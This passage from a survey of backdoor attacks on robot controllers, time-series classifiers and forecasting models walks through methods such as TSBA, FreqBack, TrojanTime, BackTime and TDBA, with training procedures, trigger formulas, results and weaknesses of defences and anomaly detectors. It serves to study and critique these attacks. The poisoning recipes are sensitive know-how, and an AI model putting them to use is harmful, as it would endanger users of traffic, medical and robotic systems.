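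A robot's actions, such as the force at each joint, vary continuously, so an attacker can't expect to match a target action exactly. Rathbun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if every component of the action was within 0.2 of its target. In three simulated control tasks with 1% of steps poisoned, Daze succeeded 92% to 99% of the time. TrojDRL succeeded 20% to 66% of the time and SleeperNets at most 8%, but both were adapted from attacks designed for a short list of possible actions.

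They then transferred backdoored agents to two real robots. With the trigger in view, one wheeled robot sped up and crashed at an intersection, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. The robot tests were demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar attack on a real wheeled robot. The attack uses printed triggers, and the attacker can alter only some of the robot's inputs.

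Newer robot controllers take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *TMT* (2026) illustrates several backdoors in them, including one that makes a robot pick up a "toxic box" instead of the objects it was told to move. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger sets off a sequence of actions chosen in advance. The controller in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) outputs 50 steps of movement at a time. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces the robot's reported joint positions at every step with the starting positions plus a learned change. Both the trigger and the output are lists of numbers, as in an attack on a forecasting model.

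## Triggers in time-series classifiers

A time-series classifier assigns one label to a whole recording. ECG5000, a common test dataset, has 5,000 heartbeats of 140 measurements each, which the classifier sorts into five types. Other classifiers recognise a household appliance from its electricity use, or a gesture from the acceleration of the hand. A backdoor in a heartbeat classifier could make it label an abnormal heartbeat as normal whenever the recording contains the trigger.

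These recordings leave much less room for a trigger than a second of speech, which has 16,000 values. A recorded heartbeat has only 140, and a doctor can see them all in one line on a chart.

### Why a patch transfers badly

Jiang and colleagues tried a time-series version of the image patch. They altered 5% of the values in a series, setting them alternately to the series' highest and lowest values. They put this pattern either at the start of the series or over its peaks or troughs.

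A trigger that covers 5% of a 140-value heartbeat recording changes seven values. If the recording normally starts near 0 and ranges from −2 to 3, with the trigger it starts 3, −2, 3, −2, 3, −2, 3, a zigzag that anyone who plots the recording will see.

The pattern also works badly as a trigger. With 10% of the training series poisoned, a fixed pattern at the start had an attack success rate between 42.5% and 62.4%, while a patch can reach 99% on MNIST at the same poisoning rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond weakly to steep jumps and that natural peaks and troughs mask them. The choice of values may also weaken the trigger, because every clean series reaches its own highest and lowest values somewhere, which makes them less distinctive than a bright pixel in the dark corner of an MNIST image.

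Some of the successes may be due to chance. KickvsPunch, one of the datasets, has only 26 recordings in two classes, and classifiers trained on clean data were right 51% to 54% of the time. A model that guesses between two labels will give the attacker's label to about half the recordings. The fixed pattern succeeded 53% to 55% of the time on this dataset, which suggests that the pattern had almost no effect.

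Fixed triggers did better in some later tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, replaced 15 values of a series with a patch of random noise, using a different patch for each target label. The average success rate across five architectures was between 45% and 86%, depending on the dataset. On UWave, a hand-gesture dataset, the patches worked 98.9% of the time in a convolutional network but only 15.9% in an LSTM.

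These tests favoured the attacker, because half of the training data carried triggers and 15 values is half of a series in the shortest dataset. A fixed trigger can work on some models, but it is unreliable.

### A separate trigger for every series

Jiang and colleagues' own attack, TSBA (Time Series Backdoor Attack), uses a small neural network to generate a different trigger for each series. The trigger is as long as the series and changes all of it slightly instead of replacing a few values. If g is the generator and x the series, then

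triggered series = x + clip(g(x))

The clip function keeps each value of the trigger within 10% of the range of x, which is its highest value minus its lowest. For a heartbeat with values from −2 to 3, the range is 5, so the trigger can move each measurement by at most 0.5. The triggers were usually much smaller, averaging 2.1% of the range.

The generator and the classifier train in alternation:

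1. Train the classifier on clean series for 20 passes through the data.
2. Choose 10% of the training series at random to carry triggers.
3. Adjust the generator so that the current classifier gives the target label to these series once they carry their triggers.
4. Make new triggers with the improved generator, add them to the chosen series and change the labels to the target label.
5. Train the classifier on the clean and poisoned series together.
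6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for up to 500 passes.

In step 3, the generator searches for a pattern that the classifier already responds to slightly, and in step 5 the classifier learns to respond to it more strongly. Jiang and colleagues designed the attack this way because clean signals tend to overwhelm a simple trigger during ordinary training.

The experiments cover two threat models. In one, the attacker controls training, publishes the finished classifier and keeps the generator for later use. In the other, the attacker only supplies data, using the generator to poison 10% of the training series, and the victim trains a new classifier on that data.

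The tests covered 13 datasets, eight with a single channel and five with several. Each dataset was tested with an LSTM and two convolutional networks, a TCN and a ResNet. The table shows averages over the 39 combinations. It also includes a stronger baseline, which adds to every series the same noise, modelled on power-line interference in heart recordings.

| Trigger | Average success | Lowest and highest success | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
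|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start | 52.2% | 42.5%–62.4% | 6.0 |
| Fixed pattern over peaks or troughs | 53.9% | 44.2%–62.0% | 8.5 |
| Power-line noise | 74.0% | 64.3%–80.6% | 5.4 |
| TSBA, attacker controls training | 99.0% | 94.5%–100% | 2.4 |
| TSBA, attacker only supplies data | 81.6% | 69.4%–94.0% | 4.9 |

Much of TSBA's advantage depends on the attacker controlling the training. When the attacker only supplies data, TSBA beats the power-line noise by less than eight points on average. Its triggers are still much harder to see, because the noise had an amplitude of 10% of the range and left a sawtooth pattern across the whole series.

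These figures are somewhat rough. Several datasets are tiny, and a tenth of the training data in KickvsPunch is only two or three recordings. Training also stopped when attack success and clean accuracy were best on the validation data, which may inflate the results.

An attacker can use one trigger generator for many datasets. Jiang and colleagues trained a universal generator on ten single-channel datasets and used it to poison all 13 test datasets, applying it to each channel separately when a dataset had several. Its attack success rate was at most four percentage points below that of the dataset-specific generators when the attacker only supplied data, and clean accuracy was usually higher.

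Using the backdoor is harder than showing a sticker to a camera because the attacker has to run the generator on each recording, and the limit on the trigger's size depends on the highest and lowest values of the complete series. The attack is therefore better suited to someone who can alter a stored or transmitted recording than to someone trying to influence a sensor while it records.

TSBA's generator learns by finding small changes that fool a classifier, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. Some of its triggers might therefore fool a clean model too. Jiang and colleagues do not report that test, so it's unclear how much of TSBA's success comes from the backdoor. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) describes an attacker who makes a separate trigger for each sensor reading but sees only the model's outputs and can't influence training. Despite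 the paper's title, these triggers are adversarial examples, because the attacker plants nothing in the model.

### TSBA against three defences

Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA against three defences designed for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse looks for triggers and trains the model to ignore any it finds, fine-pruning removes inactive neurons and retrains the rest, and adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. The table shows the smallest and largest drops in attack success rate for each defence across the 13 datasets, in percentage points.

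| Defence | Fixed pattern at the start | Power-line noise | TSBA, attacker controls training | TSBA, attacker only supplies data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 42–59 | 25–42 | 0–3 | 1–5 |
| Fine-pruning | 38–55 | 59–74 | 2–4 | 3–8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 44–58 | 62–77 | 5–9 | 6–9 |

The defences almost eliminated the fixed pattern in most cases but barely affected TSBA. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every input, but TSBA's triggers differ between series. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pruning had little effect on TSBA because the network mixes the trigger with the clean signal so thoroughly that no separate group of neurons handles it.

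The tests used a fourth architecture, a fully convolutional network, but Jiang and colleagues calculated these drops from the main results, which don't include it. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. On KickvsPunch, for example, Neural Cleanse cut the fixed pattern's success rate to about 2%, but a model that is right about half the time should give the target label to many recordings by mistake.

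Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-pruning test on seven datasets and found TSBA much less resistant than Jiang and colleagues had reported. They removed 30% of the neurons, as in the original test, and retrained for ten passes. TSBA's average success rate fell from 89.6–100% to 36.8–65.2%, depending on the dataset, so the backdoor still often worked.

*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) takes a different approach and defends the model during training.

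### Searching for a better trigger

Before TSBA, *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, which treats trigger design as an optimization problem with several objectives and constraints. On six datasets and six kinds of classifier, it reached 100% success in most cases without lowering clean accuracy.

The search takes a lot of computing. Huang and colleagues tested a version that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best triggers in a collection of candidates. It took about 34 hours to make triggers for 352 gesture recordings, compared with 28 seconds for TSBA. Its average success rates were between 89.5% and 100% on three small datasets, the only ones where running it was practical.

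Their own attack, FreqBack, is based on the idea that a trigger fails when it changes frequencies that the model mostly ignores. Like an image, a time series is a sum of slow and fast waves. FreqBack measures how sensitive a model is to each frequency by adding a wave of that frequency to clean series and recording how much the loss rises:

sensitivity to frequency k = average of [L(f(x + c·uₖ), y) − L(f(x), y)]

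Here f is the model, L the loss and y the correct label of the series x. The wave of frequency k is uₖ, and c sets its size. Suppose the average loss is 0.20 on clean series, 0.55 with a slow wave added and 0.22 with a fast one. The sensitivities are 0.35 and 0.02, so a trigger made of slow waves should work better. Hammoud and Ghanem had chosen frequencies for image triggers in much the same way.

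Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a series step by step, responded more to slow waves, while convolutional networks responded more to medium and fast ones. The noise patches and TSBA triggers that Huang and colleagues examined in one recurrent network mostly changed frequencies to which that network was not very sensitive. These differences in sensitivity could explain why the same patch works on one model and fails on another.

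FreqBack then computes a trigger for each series by minimising a sum of three terms:

L(f(x + trigger), y′) + α · (mismatch with the sensitivities) + β · (size of the trigger)

The first term is small when the model predicts the target label y′. The second is small when the trigger's frequencies match those the model is sensitive to, and the third keeps the trigger small. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms. The attacker computes triggers, trains the model on them and repeats this three times.

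In a demanding test where the attacker picks a random wrong label for each series, the attack's average success rate was above 90% on all eight datasets, and average clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. TSBA can't target a different label for each series because its generator receives only the series, not the label the attacker wants. On UWave, which has eight classes, TSBA produced the chosen label 11.8% of the time, no better than picking one of the seven wrong labels at random. With a single target label, its average success rate was between 89.6% and 100%, depending on the dataset.

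The sensitivity measurements seem to matter less than the paper's explanation implies. When Huang and colleagues removed the second term from the sum, the average success rate was still between 88% and 100% on the seven datasets they tested. Restoring it changed the rate by −1.8 to +2.9 points. Most of FreqBack's success therefore seems to come from optimising a trigger for each series against the model.

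That also makes FreqBack hard to distinguish from an adversarial attack. To use the backdoor, the attacker must solve the same minimisation for each new recording, using the backdoored model. The success rate therefore reflects both the backdoor and the model's ordinary weakness to optimised changes. FreqBack also needs full control of training, and half of the training data carried triggers in these tests, a setting that Huang and colleagues describe as ideal for the attacker.

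After fine-pruning, FreqBack's average success rate was still between 59% and 95%, depending on the dataset, when all series had the same target label. A defender who knows about the attack can detect it more often. When Huang and colleagues added the frequency sensitivities to Neural Cleanse's search, it identified the right target label in 10 of 15 backdoored models, up from three. Removing the backdoor was harder, and in some models the attack still worked more than 90% of the time after the defence. In one model the defence removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 32%.

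### Attacking a finished model without its data

According to *BadTime* (2025), an early attack called BackTransfer used triangular waves as triggers for a backdoor in pretrained time-series models, and the backdoor remained when others adapted the models to their own tasks. However, an attacker who obtains someone else's finished model may have no training data, and retraining the model on unrelated data can make it worse at its original task.

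*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by using the model to make substitute data. The attacker takes any available time-series dataset and stretches or shortens its series to the length the model expects. For each series and each class, the attacker computes an adversarial change that makes the model choose that class. The altered series may look nothing like heartbeats, but they produce activity inside the model similar to that of real examples from every class.

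The attacker then records the scores that the original model gives to each altered series and continues training with the loss

L = (difference from the original scores) + (loss on triggered copies with the target label)

The first term keeps the model's behaviour on inputs without a trigger close to the original, and the second plants the backdoor. The attacker also freezes the layers that rescale signals inside the network using averages from the original training data, because these layers would otherwise adapt to the substitute data.

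Each part of the method helps in some models. The attack worked every time on ECG5000 with a fixed trigger in InceptionTime, a convolutional network. Its success rate fell to 19.6% without the frozen layers and to 43.2% without the adversarial changes. Leaving out the original scores lowered clean accuracy on the same dataset from 93.6% to 61.4% in a network that combines an LSTM with convolutional layers.

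Across eight datasets and four architectures, a fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, but average clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. Some of the attacks were useless despite the high average success rate. On Haptics, a dataset with five classes, the trigger succeeded 100% of the time against one architecture, but clean accuracy fell from 50% to 19.5%. A model would score about the same by giving every series the same label, so an owner who tested the poisoned model would reject it.

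In 14 of the 32 combinations of dataset and architecture, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by no more than five points. Four of those combinations are on the Earthquakes dataset, where all four architectures ended with exactly the same clean accuracy, 74.8%, and may have been giving every series the same label.

TrojanTime's results reverse Jiang and colleagues' ranking of simple triggers. Patches succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average, and power-line waves only 66% to 67%. Dong and colleagues suggest that replacing part of a series disturbs its frequencies more than adding a weak wave does. They support this by noting that faster waves worked better than slower ones, but the average success rates for the three wavelengths differ by less than two percentage points. The two attacks also train their models very differently, so neither ranking is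 likely to hold for time-series classifiers in general.

Dong and colleagues also tried to remove their own backdoor. Their defence picks out the 5% of training series that cause the strongest responses in the later layers, treats them as poisoned and trains the model to unlearn them. On ECG5000, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 15.1% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On Coffee, a much smaller dataset, it cut the rate from 76.9% to 29.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 54.2%.

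## How a forecasting model is backdoored

To backdoor a forecasting model, an attacker has to make it predict a chosen sequence of numbers rather than a single label. BackTime, an attack that Lin and colleagues designed for multivariate series, inserts a short trigger into the training series and places the target pattern directly after it. A model trained on that series learns that the pattern follows the trigger, just as it learns that a morning rise in traffic leads to a rush hour.

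Traffic is also their main example of the danger. Several countries use forecasts to time traffic lights, so false forecasts could cause widespread jams.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker can read and alter the training series but does not train the model. They choose which channels to target, such as the sensors along one motorway, and when to insert the poison. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to delayed target patterns and specifies the same threat model, in which the attacker has full access to the training data but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, training algorithm or settings.

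To use the backdoor, the attacker also needs access to the running model's live inputs, and must write the trigger into the target channels before the model reads them. TSBA's generator needs the complete recording, but a road sensor sends each reading to the forecasting system as it is taken. To alter the nine o'clock reading, the attacker must know the new value before nine o'clock.

BackTime therefore computes its trigger from earlier readings alone. In the main experiments, the trigger is four steps long and depends on the six readings before it. The model reads 12 steps and predicts the next 12, and the target pattern fills the first seven predicted steps. The traffic datasets have one reading every five minutes, so BackTime uses 30 minutes of readings to compute a 20-minute trigger, which is meant to control the first 35 minutes of a one-hour forecast.

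### Writing the trigger and the target pattern

BackTime replaces the readings at the trigger and target steps. Each new value is the last clean reading before the trigger plus a small deviation:

trigger step j: last clean reading + gⱼ

target step j: last clean reading + pⱼ

The attacker chooses the target deviations p in advance, and a small network computes the trigger deviations g. Both end up in the training data, where someone might inspect them, so Lin and colleagues cap each trigger deviation at 0.2 standard deviations of the data and each target deviation at 0.4.

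Suppose a sensor's counts have a standard deviation of 50, which makes the limits 10 and 20. The last clean count is 100, and traffic is rising:

| Part of the series | Real counts | Poisoned counts |
|---|---|---|
| Last clean reading | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger | 104, 109, 115, 120 | 106, 92, 107, 95 |
| Target pattern | 126, 131, 137, 142, 148, 153, 159 | 100, 107, 114, 120, 114, 107, 100 |
| Next reading | 164 | 164 |

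The poisoned counts stay within 20 of the last clean reading, but they end up 59 below the real count, and the series then jumps from 100 to 164. The gap can grow this large because the limits restrict how far the poison moves from recent readings, not from the real counts. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because the attacker cannot know the real future when using the backdoor. The rule hides the poison well when traffic is steady and less well when traffic is changing fast.

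### Choosing when to poison

To find out which time steps are easiest to attack, Lin and colleagues trained a clean model on PEMS03, a set of traffic records from 358 Californian road sensors. They sorted the time steps into ten groups by the model's forecasting error. For each group, they inserted a simple fixed trigger and target pattern at every step, trained a new model on the poisoned data and measured how much closer its forecasts came to the target pattern than the clean model's did.

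The attack worked better on groups of time steps with higher forecasting errors, so BackTime ranks all the time steps by a clean model's error and poisons the 3% with the highest error. Turner and colleagues had to distort images to make their content a poor guide to the label, whereas BackTime picks time steps where the recent readings are already a poor guide to the next values.

The measure may exaggerate the effect. It subtracts the clean model's error from the poisoned model's error, so a group can also score well because the clean model was already far from the target pattern. An attacker also cannot use the ranking to time a live attack, since it requires the readings that come afterwards.

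### A trigger for each channel

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a trigger that works on one channel will probably work on similar ones, so BackTime first measures how similar the target channels are. It breaks each channel's full history into waves, keeps the 200 slowest and uses a small neural network to turn them into a list of features. The similarity of two channels is the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, which is near 1 when the lists point the same way. Using only slow waves makes the comparison depend on daily cycles and longer trends instead of noise.

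A second network, called a graph convolutional network, then computes the triggers. It mixes the recent readings of the target channels according to their similarity. Liu and colleagues, who reuse this generator, write its core as a product of three matrices:

raw trigger = A · H · W

H contains the six latest clean readings of each target channel, A the similarities, and W the learned weights that turn six numbers into four. If two sensors have a similarity of 0.9, each one's trigger depends on the other's readings with a weight of 0.9. BackTime uses two such layers. Its triggers change with the traffic, unlike a fixed patch on an image.

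Left alone, the generator kept making its triggers larger. Lin and colleagues suggest that forecasting models learn large deviations more easily. Penalising size required a lot of tuning, so they applied a fixed limit through the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1:

trigger = limit · tanh(raw trigger)

With a limit of 10, the deviation never exceeds 10, whatever the raw value. A raw value of 0.5 gives a deviation of 4.6, and a raw value of 5 gives 9.999.

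The attack also includes a penalty on the sum of each channel's trigger over time, to make the triggers fluctuate as real readings do. The deviations in the example, 6, −8, 7 and −5, add up to 0 and incur no penalty, while 6, 8, 7 and 5 add up to 26. But the penalty does not guarantee rapid fluctuation, because −5, −5, 5, 5 also adds up to 0.

### Training the generator against a surrogate

The attacker again faces a nested problem, because the best trigger depends on the model that the victim will train on the poisoned series. They cannot see that model, so they train a surrogate. Lin and colleagues used FEDformer, a forecasting network that analyses series by frequency. The procedure is as follows:

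1. Train the surrogate on the clean series until it forecasts reasonably well.
2. Rank the time steps by forecasting error and select those to poison.
3. Generate triggers for the selected times and write them into the series, each followed by the target pattern.
4. Train the surrogate on the poisoned series with an ordinary forecasting loss.
5. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator so that the surrogate's forecasts after a trigger move closer to the target pattern.
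6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then generate the final triggers and release the poisoned series.

Without the first step, the generator's performance fluctuated a lot early on, because it was learning from a surrogate that could not yet forecast. Step 5 simplifies the nested problem by calculating only how a change in the trigger would affect the current surrogate, not the surrogate's later training.

### Windows that contain part of the poison

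Because training windows overlap, many contain only part of the poison, and the generator needs a rule for how much each one counts. Lin and colleagues assume that the backdoor activates only if the window contains the whole trigger, and they weight such windows by how much of the target pattern the model still has to predict:

weight = η(target steps in the horizon / length of the target pattern) if the whole trigger is in the window, and 0 otherwise

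They describe η as a decreasing function with η(1) = 1 and η(0) = 0. No decreasing function satisfies both conditions, and their experiments use η(x) = x, which increases. Liu and colleagues use the same function and describe the weight as growing with the visible share of the pattern. The weight does decrease as the window slides forward and takes in more of the pattern.

Take the four-step trigger, the seven-step target pattern and windows and horizons of 12 steps. If the forecast starts k steps after the end of the trigger, k steps of the pattern are already in the past and the weight is (7 − k)/7:

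| Start of the forecast | Trigger steps in the window | Target steps in the horizon | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step before the trigger ends | 3 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| k = 0 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 1 |
| k = 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 4/7 |
| k = 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 | 1/7 |
| k = 7 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| k = 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

In the first row, the model would have to predict the whole target pattern, but the window cuts off the last step of the trigger, so the weight is 0. In the last row, the window has moved past the first trigger step. Seven windows around each insertion have positive weights, which add up to 4.

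These weights affect only the training of the generator. The victim's algorithm treats all windows alike, including those that contain fragments. In the k = 3 window, the victim's model receives the trigger and the first three target values as input and learns to continue the pattern. When the attacker uses the backdoor, real readings follow the trigger instead of target values, unless the attacker overwrites those readings too, so the forecast made immediately after the trigger best matches what the model learned.

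Gaps in the data could defeat the attack. Lin and colleagues say that a model may not recognise a trigger with missing readings, and they leave designing triggers that still work when incomplete as an open problem. They also do not expect BackTime to work on models that fill gaps in a series, because those models use the readings on both sides of a gap and depend less on the earlier ones.

### Measuring success without labels

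Lin and colleagues evaluate an attack on a forecaster with two average errors rather than a success rate, because a forecast can be close to the target pattern without matching it. The clean error measures how far forecasts from clean inputs are from the true future, and the target error measures how far forecasts from triggered inputs are from the target pattern. The attacker wants both to be low. If the pattern begins 100, 107, 114 and the model predicts 104, 109, 111, the differences are 4, 2 and 3, so the target error over these steps is their average, 3.

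Both errors are in the units of the data, so they are not comparable between datasets. A low target error also means little if the target pattern resembles what would have happened anyway, so it needs to be compared with the target error of a model that has no backdoor.

The main experiments used five datasets and three forecasting models, FEDformer, TimesNet and Autoformer. Three of the datasets are Californian traffic records, Weather has 21 weather measurements, and ETTm1 has an electricity transformer's oil temperature and six load measurements. The attack poisoned 3% of time steps and 30% of channels, with a target pattern that rises to a peak and falls back. The table gives averages over the three models. The random trigger is a baseline that inserts one fixed run of random deviations, within the same size limit, at randomly chosen times.

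| Dataset | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BackTime | Target error, no attack | Target error, random trigger | Target error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| PEMS04 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 46.8 | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| PEMS08 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 12.8 | 8.4 | 94.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the target error halved while the clean error rose by less than 6%. A rise that small would be hard to notice without an unpoisoned model for comparison. The target error fell slightly below the clean error, so the models' forecasts matched the attacker's pattern about as closely as they normally matched real traffic.

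Poisoning the Weather data seems to have improved ordinary forecasts by a third, though there is no reason to expect this from the attack. On PEMS04, the unpoisoned FEDformer had a clean error of 28.8, compared with 18.0 to 21.5 for the four poisoned versions, so the unpoisoned training run probably went badly. These two datasets are therefore poor evidence that BackTime leaves normal forecasts intact, and PEMS03 and PEMS08 are better evidence.

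The 3% poisoning rate is the share of time steps at which the attacker makes an insertion. Each insertion replaces 11 steps, four for the trigger and seven for the target pattern. The attacker therefore alters 33% of the time steps in 30% of the channels, or about 10% of all the values in the training series, and less if insertions overlap. For PEMS03, with 60% of the data used for training, this means about 470 insertions in each of 107 sensors' records. The attack still worked on PEMS03 with half as many insertions. Poisoning a larger share of channels strengthened the attack at first but then weakened it, perhaps because the relations among many target channels are harder to learn.

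### How much the generated trigger adds

The averages hide large differences between models. On PEMS03, the random trigger did nearly as well as BackTime against FEDformer but had no effect on TimesNet:

| Model | Target error, no attack | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.6 | 29.3 | 20.8 |
| FEDformer | 39.9 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Autoformer | 38.4 | 21.0 | 17.7 |

FEDformer was also the surrogate, so BackTime should have had its greatest advantage against it. On PEMS04, however, BackTime did worse than the random trigger, with a target error of 25.9 compared with the random trigger's 16.7. According to an appendix to the paper, BackTime beat every other attack on PEMS03, PEMS04 and Weather for all three models, but the paper's table contradicts this for two of the models on PEMS04.

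One of the other attacks in the comparison trains a model on the reversed series and uses it to estimate what should come before the target pattern. Another finds the stretch of training data most similar to the pattern and uses the values before it as the trigger. Both may exceed BackTime's size limit. BackTime had the lowest target error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The results are averages of three runs without error bars, so the narrow wins and losses may be due to chance.

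The comparison to unpoisoned models is also problematic because Lin and colleagues measured those models' target error on clean inputs. The drop from 35.6 to 17.5 therefore combines the effect of the backdoor with the effect of changing the inputs. Changing the inputs could have a large effect by itself. In the earlier example, the trigger replaces a steady rise with four counts around 100, and the target pattern also stays near 100. A clean model that predicted the real future exactly would have a target error of 33.4. If the altered inputs led the same model to predict a flat 100, its target error would drop to 8.9 without a backdoor.

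The random trigger partly tests whether altered inputs alone explain BackTime's results, because it also holds the last four readings close to the last clean one. It did not lower TimesNet's target error, so altered inputs alone cannot easily explain the result on that model. The check is inconclusive for FEDformer, but testing clean models on triggered inputs would settle the question.

BackTime also kept its advantage on TimesNet when the target pattern changed. For an upward trend, its target error was 22.0, compared with 29.3 for the unpoisoned model and 31.4 for the random trigger. For a pattern that rises and then falls, the errors were 21.0, 33.1 and 33.9 respectively. The triggers came from FEDformer, so these results show the poison can work on an architecture the attacker did not use.

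It is less clear which parts of BackTime matter, because the random baseline differs from it in both the trigger and the choice of times. The ablation study varies only the poisoning rates, so it does not test the attack without the similarities between channels or with randomly chosen times.

### Can a detector find the poison?

People are bad at judging whether a stretch of sensor data looks natural, so Lin and colleagues tested BackTime's stealth with two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD. Both learn what normal data look like and score new data by how unusual they are. The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned segment higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

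USAD's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 on the five datasets. GDN's was between 0.53 and 0.54 on four of them and 0.645 on Weather. Lin and colleagues conclude that detection was close to random guessing, which fits every result except GDN's on Weather. They also cite USAD's F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct. It was 0 on four datasets, meaning that USAD raised no correct alarms there. A poorly chosen alarm threshold could cause that, so the AUC is better evidence.

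*BadTime*, which presents a rival attack, later tested BackTime with the same two detectors and got less favourable results. The table shows averages over six forecasting models. "Caught" is the share of poisoned data the detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean data by mistake, so random guessing would catch 5%.

| Dataset | USAD: AUC | USAD: caught | GDN: AUC | GDN: caught |
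|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.64 | 9.8% | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.70 | 8.5% | 0.80 | 5.8% |
| ETTm1 | 0.63 | 10.8% | 0.64 | 12.7% |
| ETTm2 | 0.43 | 4.8% | 0.64 | 2.9% |
| Weather | 0.54 | 6.1% | 0.58 | 4.8% |
| Exchange | 0.46 | 0.0% | 0.59 | 0.0% |

On the first three datasets, all from electricity transformers, the AUCs were between 0.60 and 0.80, clearly better than chance. The results for the other three were mixed or closer to chance.

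The two tests differ in several ways. Lin and colleagues trained the detectors on the clean test set and then searched the poisoned training set, as a victim might before training a model. In *BadTime*, the detectors learned from clean data recorded before the test period and then searched a poisoned test series. The forecasting models in *BadTime* read 96 steps and predicted 96, instead of 12 and 12, and the attack targeted one channel instead of 30% of them. The target pattern's length was a fixed proportion of the horizon, so it was probably longer than seven steps. BackTime writes that pattern into the series along with the trigger, and the detectors may have reacted to the pattern.

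The two tests share two datasets, ETTm1 and Weather. On ETTm1, both detectors did better in *BadTime*, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64 compared with 0.53 and 0.54. On Weather, USAD's result was the same and GDN's was worse, at 0.58 compared with 0.645. How easily BackTime is detected therefore depends on the set-up as well as the data. BackTime was also a weak attack in *BadTime*, where it barely changed most of the 96-step forecasts, so its detectability there may not carry over to the shorter forecasts for which Lin and colleagues designed it.

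Even the highest AUC, 0.80 for GDN on ETTh2, would be of little practical use. GDN usually scored poisoned data higher than clean data, but seldom higher than the most unusual clean data. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean data, it caught only 5.8% of the poisoned data. If 100 of 10,100 segments were poisoned, GDN would flag about six of them along with 500 clean ones.

The detectors could find cruder changes. When *BadTime* tested them on readings shifted by three standard deviations, the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. BackTime's deviations are much smaller, and neither test used a detector designed to find them. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a detector could look for frequencies that differ from those of real data. It could also look for clusters, since generated triggers may be less varied than real readings and the same target pattern always follows them. Defences borrowed from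 classification are less promising, as *TimeGuard* examined thirteen common ones and found that they often fail on forecasting models.

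## Delayed, long-range and task-specific attacks on forecasts

BackTime's target pattern always starts at the first forecast step, in every target channel at once. The attack also depends on short forecasts, since it barely changed most of the 96-step forecasts in *BadTime*'s tests. It is designed only to bring a forecast close to a chosen pattern, whether or not that pattern would lead to a bad decision. Later attacks have loosened each of these limits, in one case by giving the attacker control of training.

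### A target pattern that appears later

Congestion reaches different roads at different times, so an attacker might want the false forecasts to start at different times too. Liu and colleagues designed TDBA (Temporally Decoupled Backdoor Attack) for this purpose. The attacker's powers and the main settings are the same as BackTime's.

At each poisoned moment, every target channel gets its own delay, which is the number of steps between the end of the trigger and the start of the target pattern. A seven-step pattern fits into a 12-step forecast in six places, so the delay can be from 0 to 5 steps.

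The trigger has to differ according to the delay. If identical triggers came before patterns at several delays, the model would learn to predict a blurred mixture of them. TDBA therefore gives its trigger generator a weight for each possible delay d, taken from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

weight of d = exp(−(d − wanted delay)² / 2σ²) / Z

The number σ sets the width of the curve and is 1 in the experiments, while Z makes the weights add up to 1. For a wanted delay of 3, the weights are:

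| Delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.243 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.054 |

The curve gives neighbouring delays, such as 2 and 3, similar weights, so what the generator learns about one helps with the other. A weight of 1 for delay 3 and 0 for the rest would identify the delay just as well, but it would make neighbouring delays as different from each other as distant ones.

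One version of TDBA adds these weights to BackTime's formula:

raw trigger = A · H · W + A · P · V

The first product is BackTime's. A holds the similarities between channels, P holds the delay weights of each target channel, and V holds more learned weights that turn the delay weights into trigger values. Because A multiplies P, a channel's trigger depends partly on the delays chosen for similar channels.

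Another version runs a forecasting model in reverse, producing a trigger from a future series that already contains the target pattern. In the paper's formula, the rest of that series consists of real readings. These exist in the training data, but an attacker using the backdoor would not have them yet and would need to substitute estimates. The graph version is more realistic because it needs only past readings.

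Liu and colleagues also changed the generator's training loss. One term covers the steps that contain the target pattern, and another covers the rest of the forecast, which the trigger should disturb as little as possible. The first term is weighted less as the delay grows, which favours short delays even though the attack is meant to work at any delay.

### How well the delay works

The target errors in the table are averages over TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer. The "copied" trigger consists of real readings that came before a stretch resembling the target pattern.

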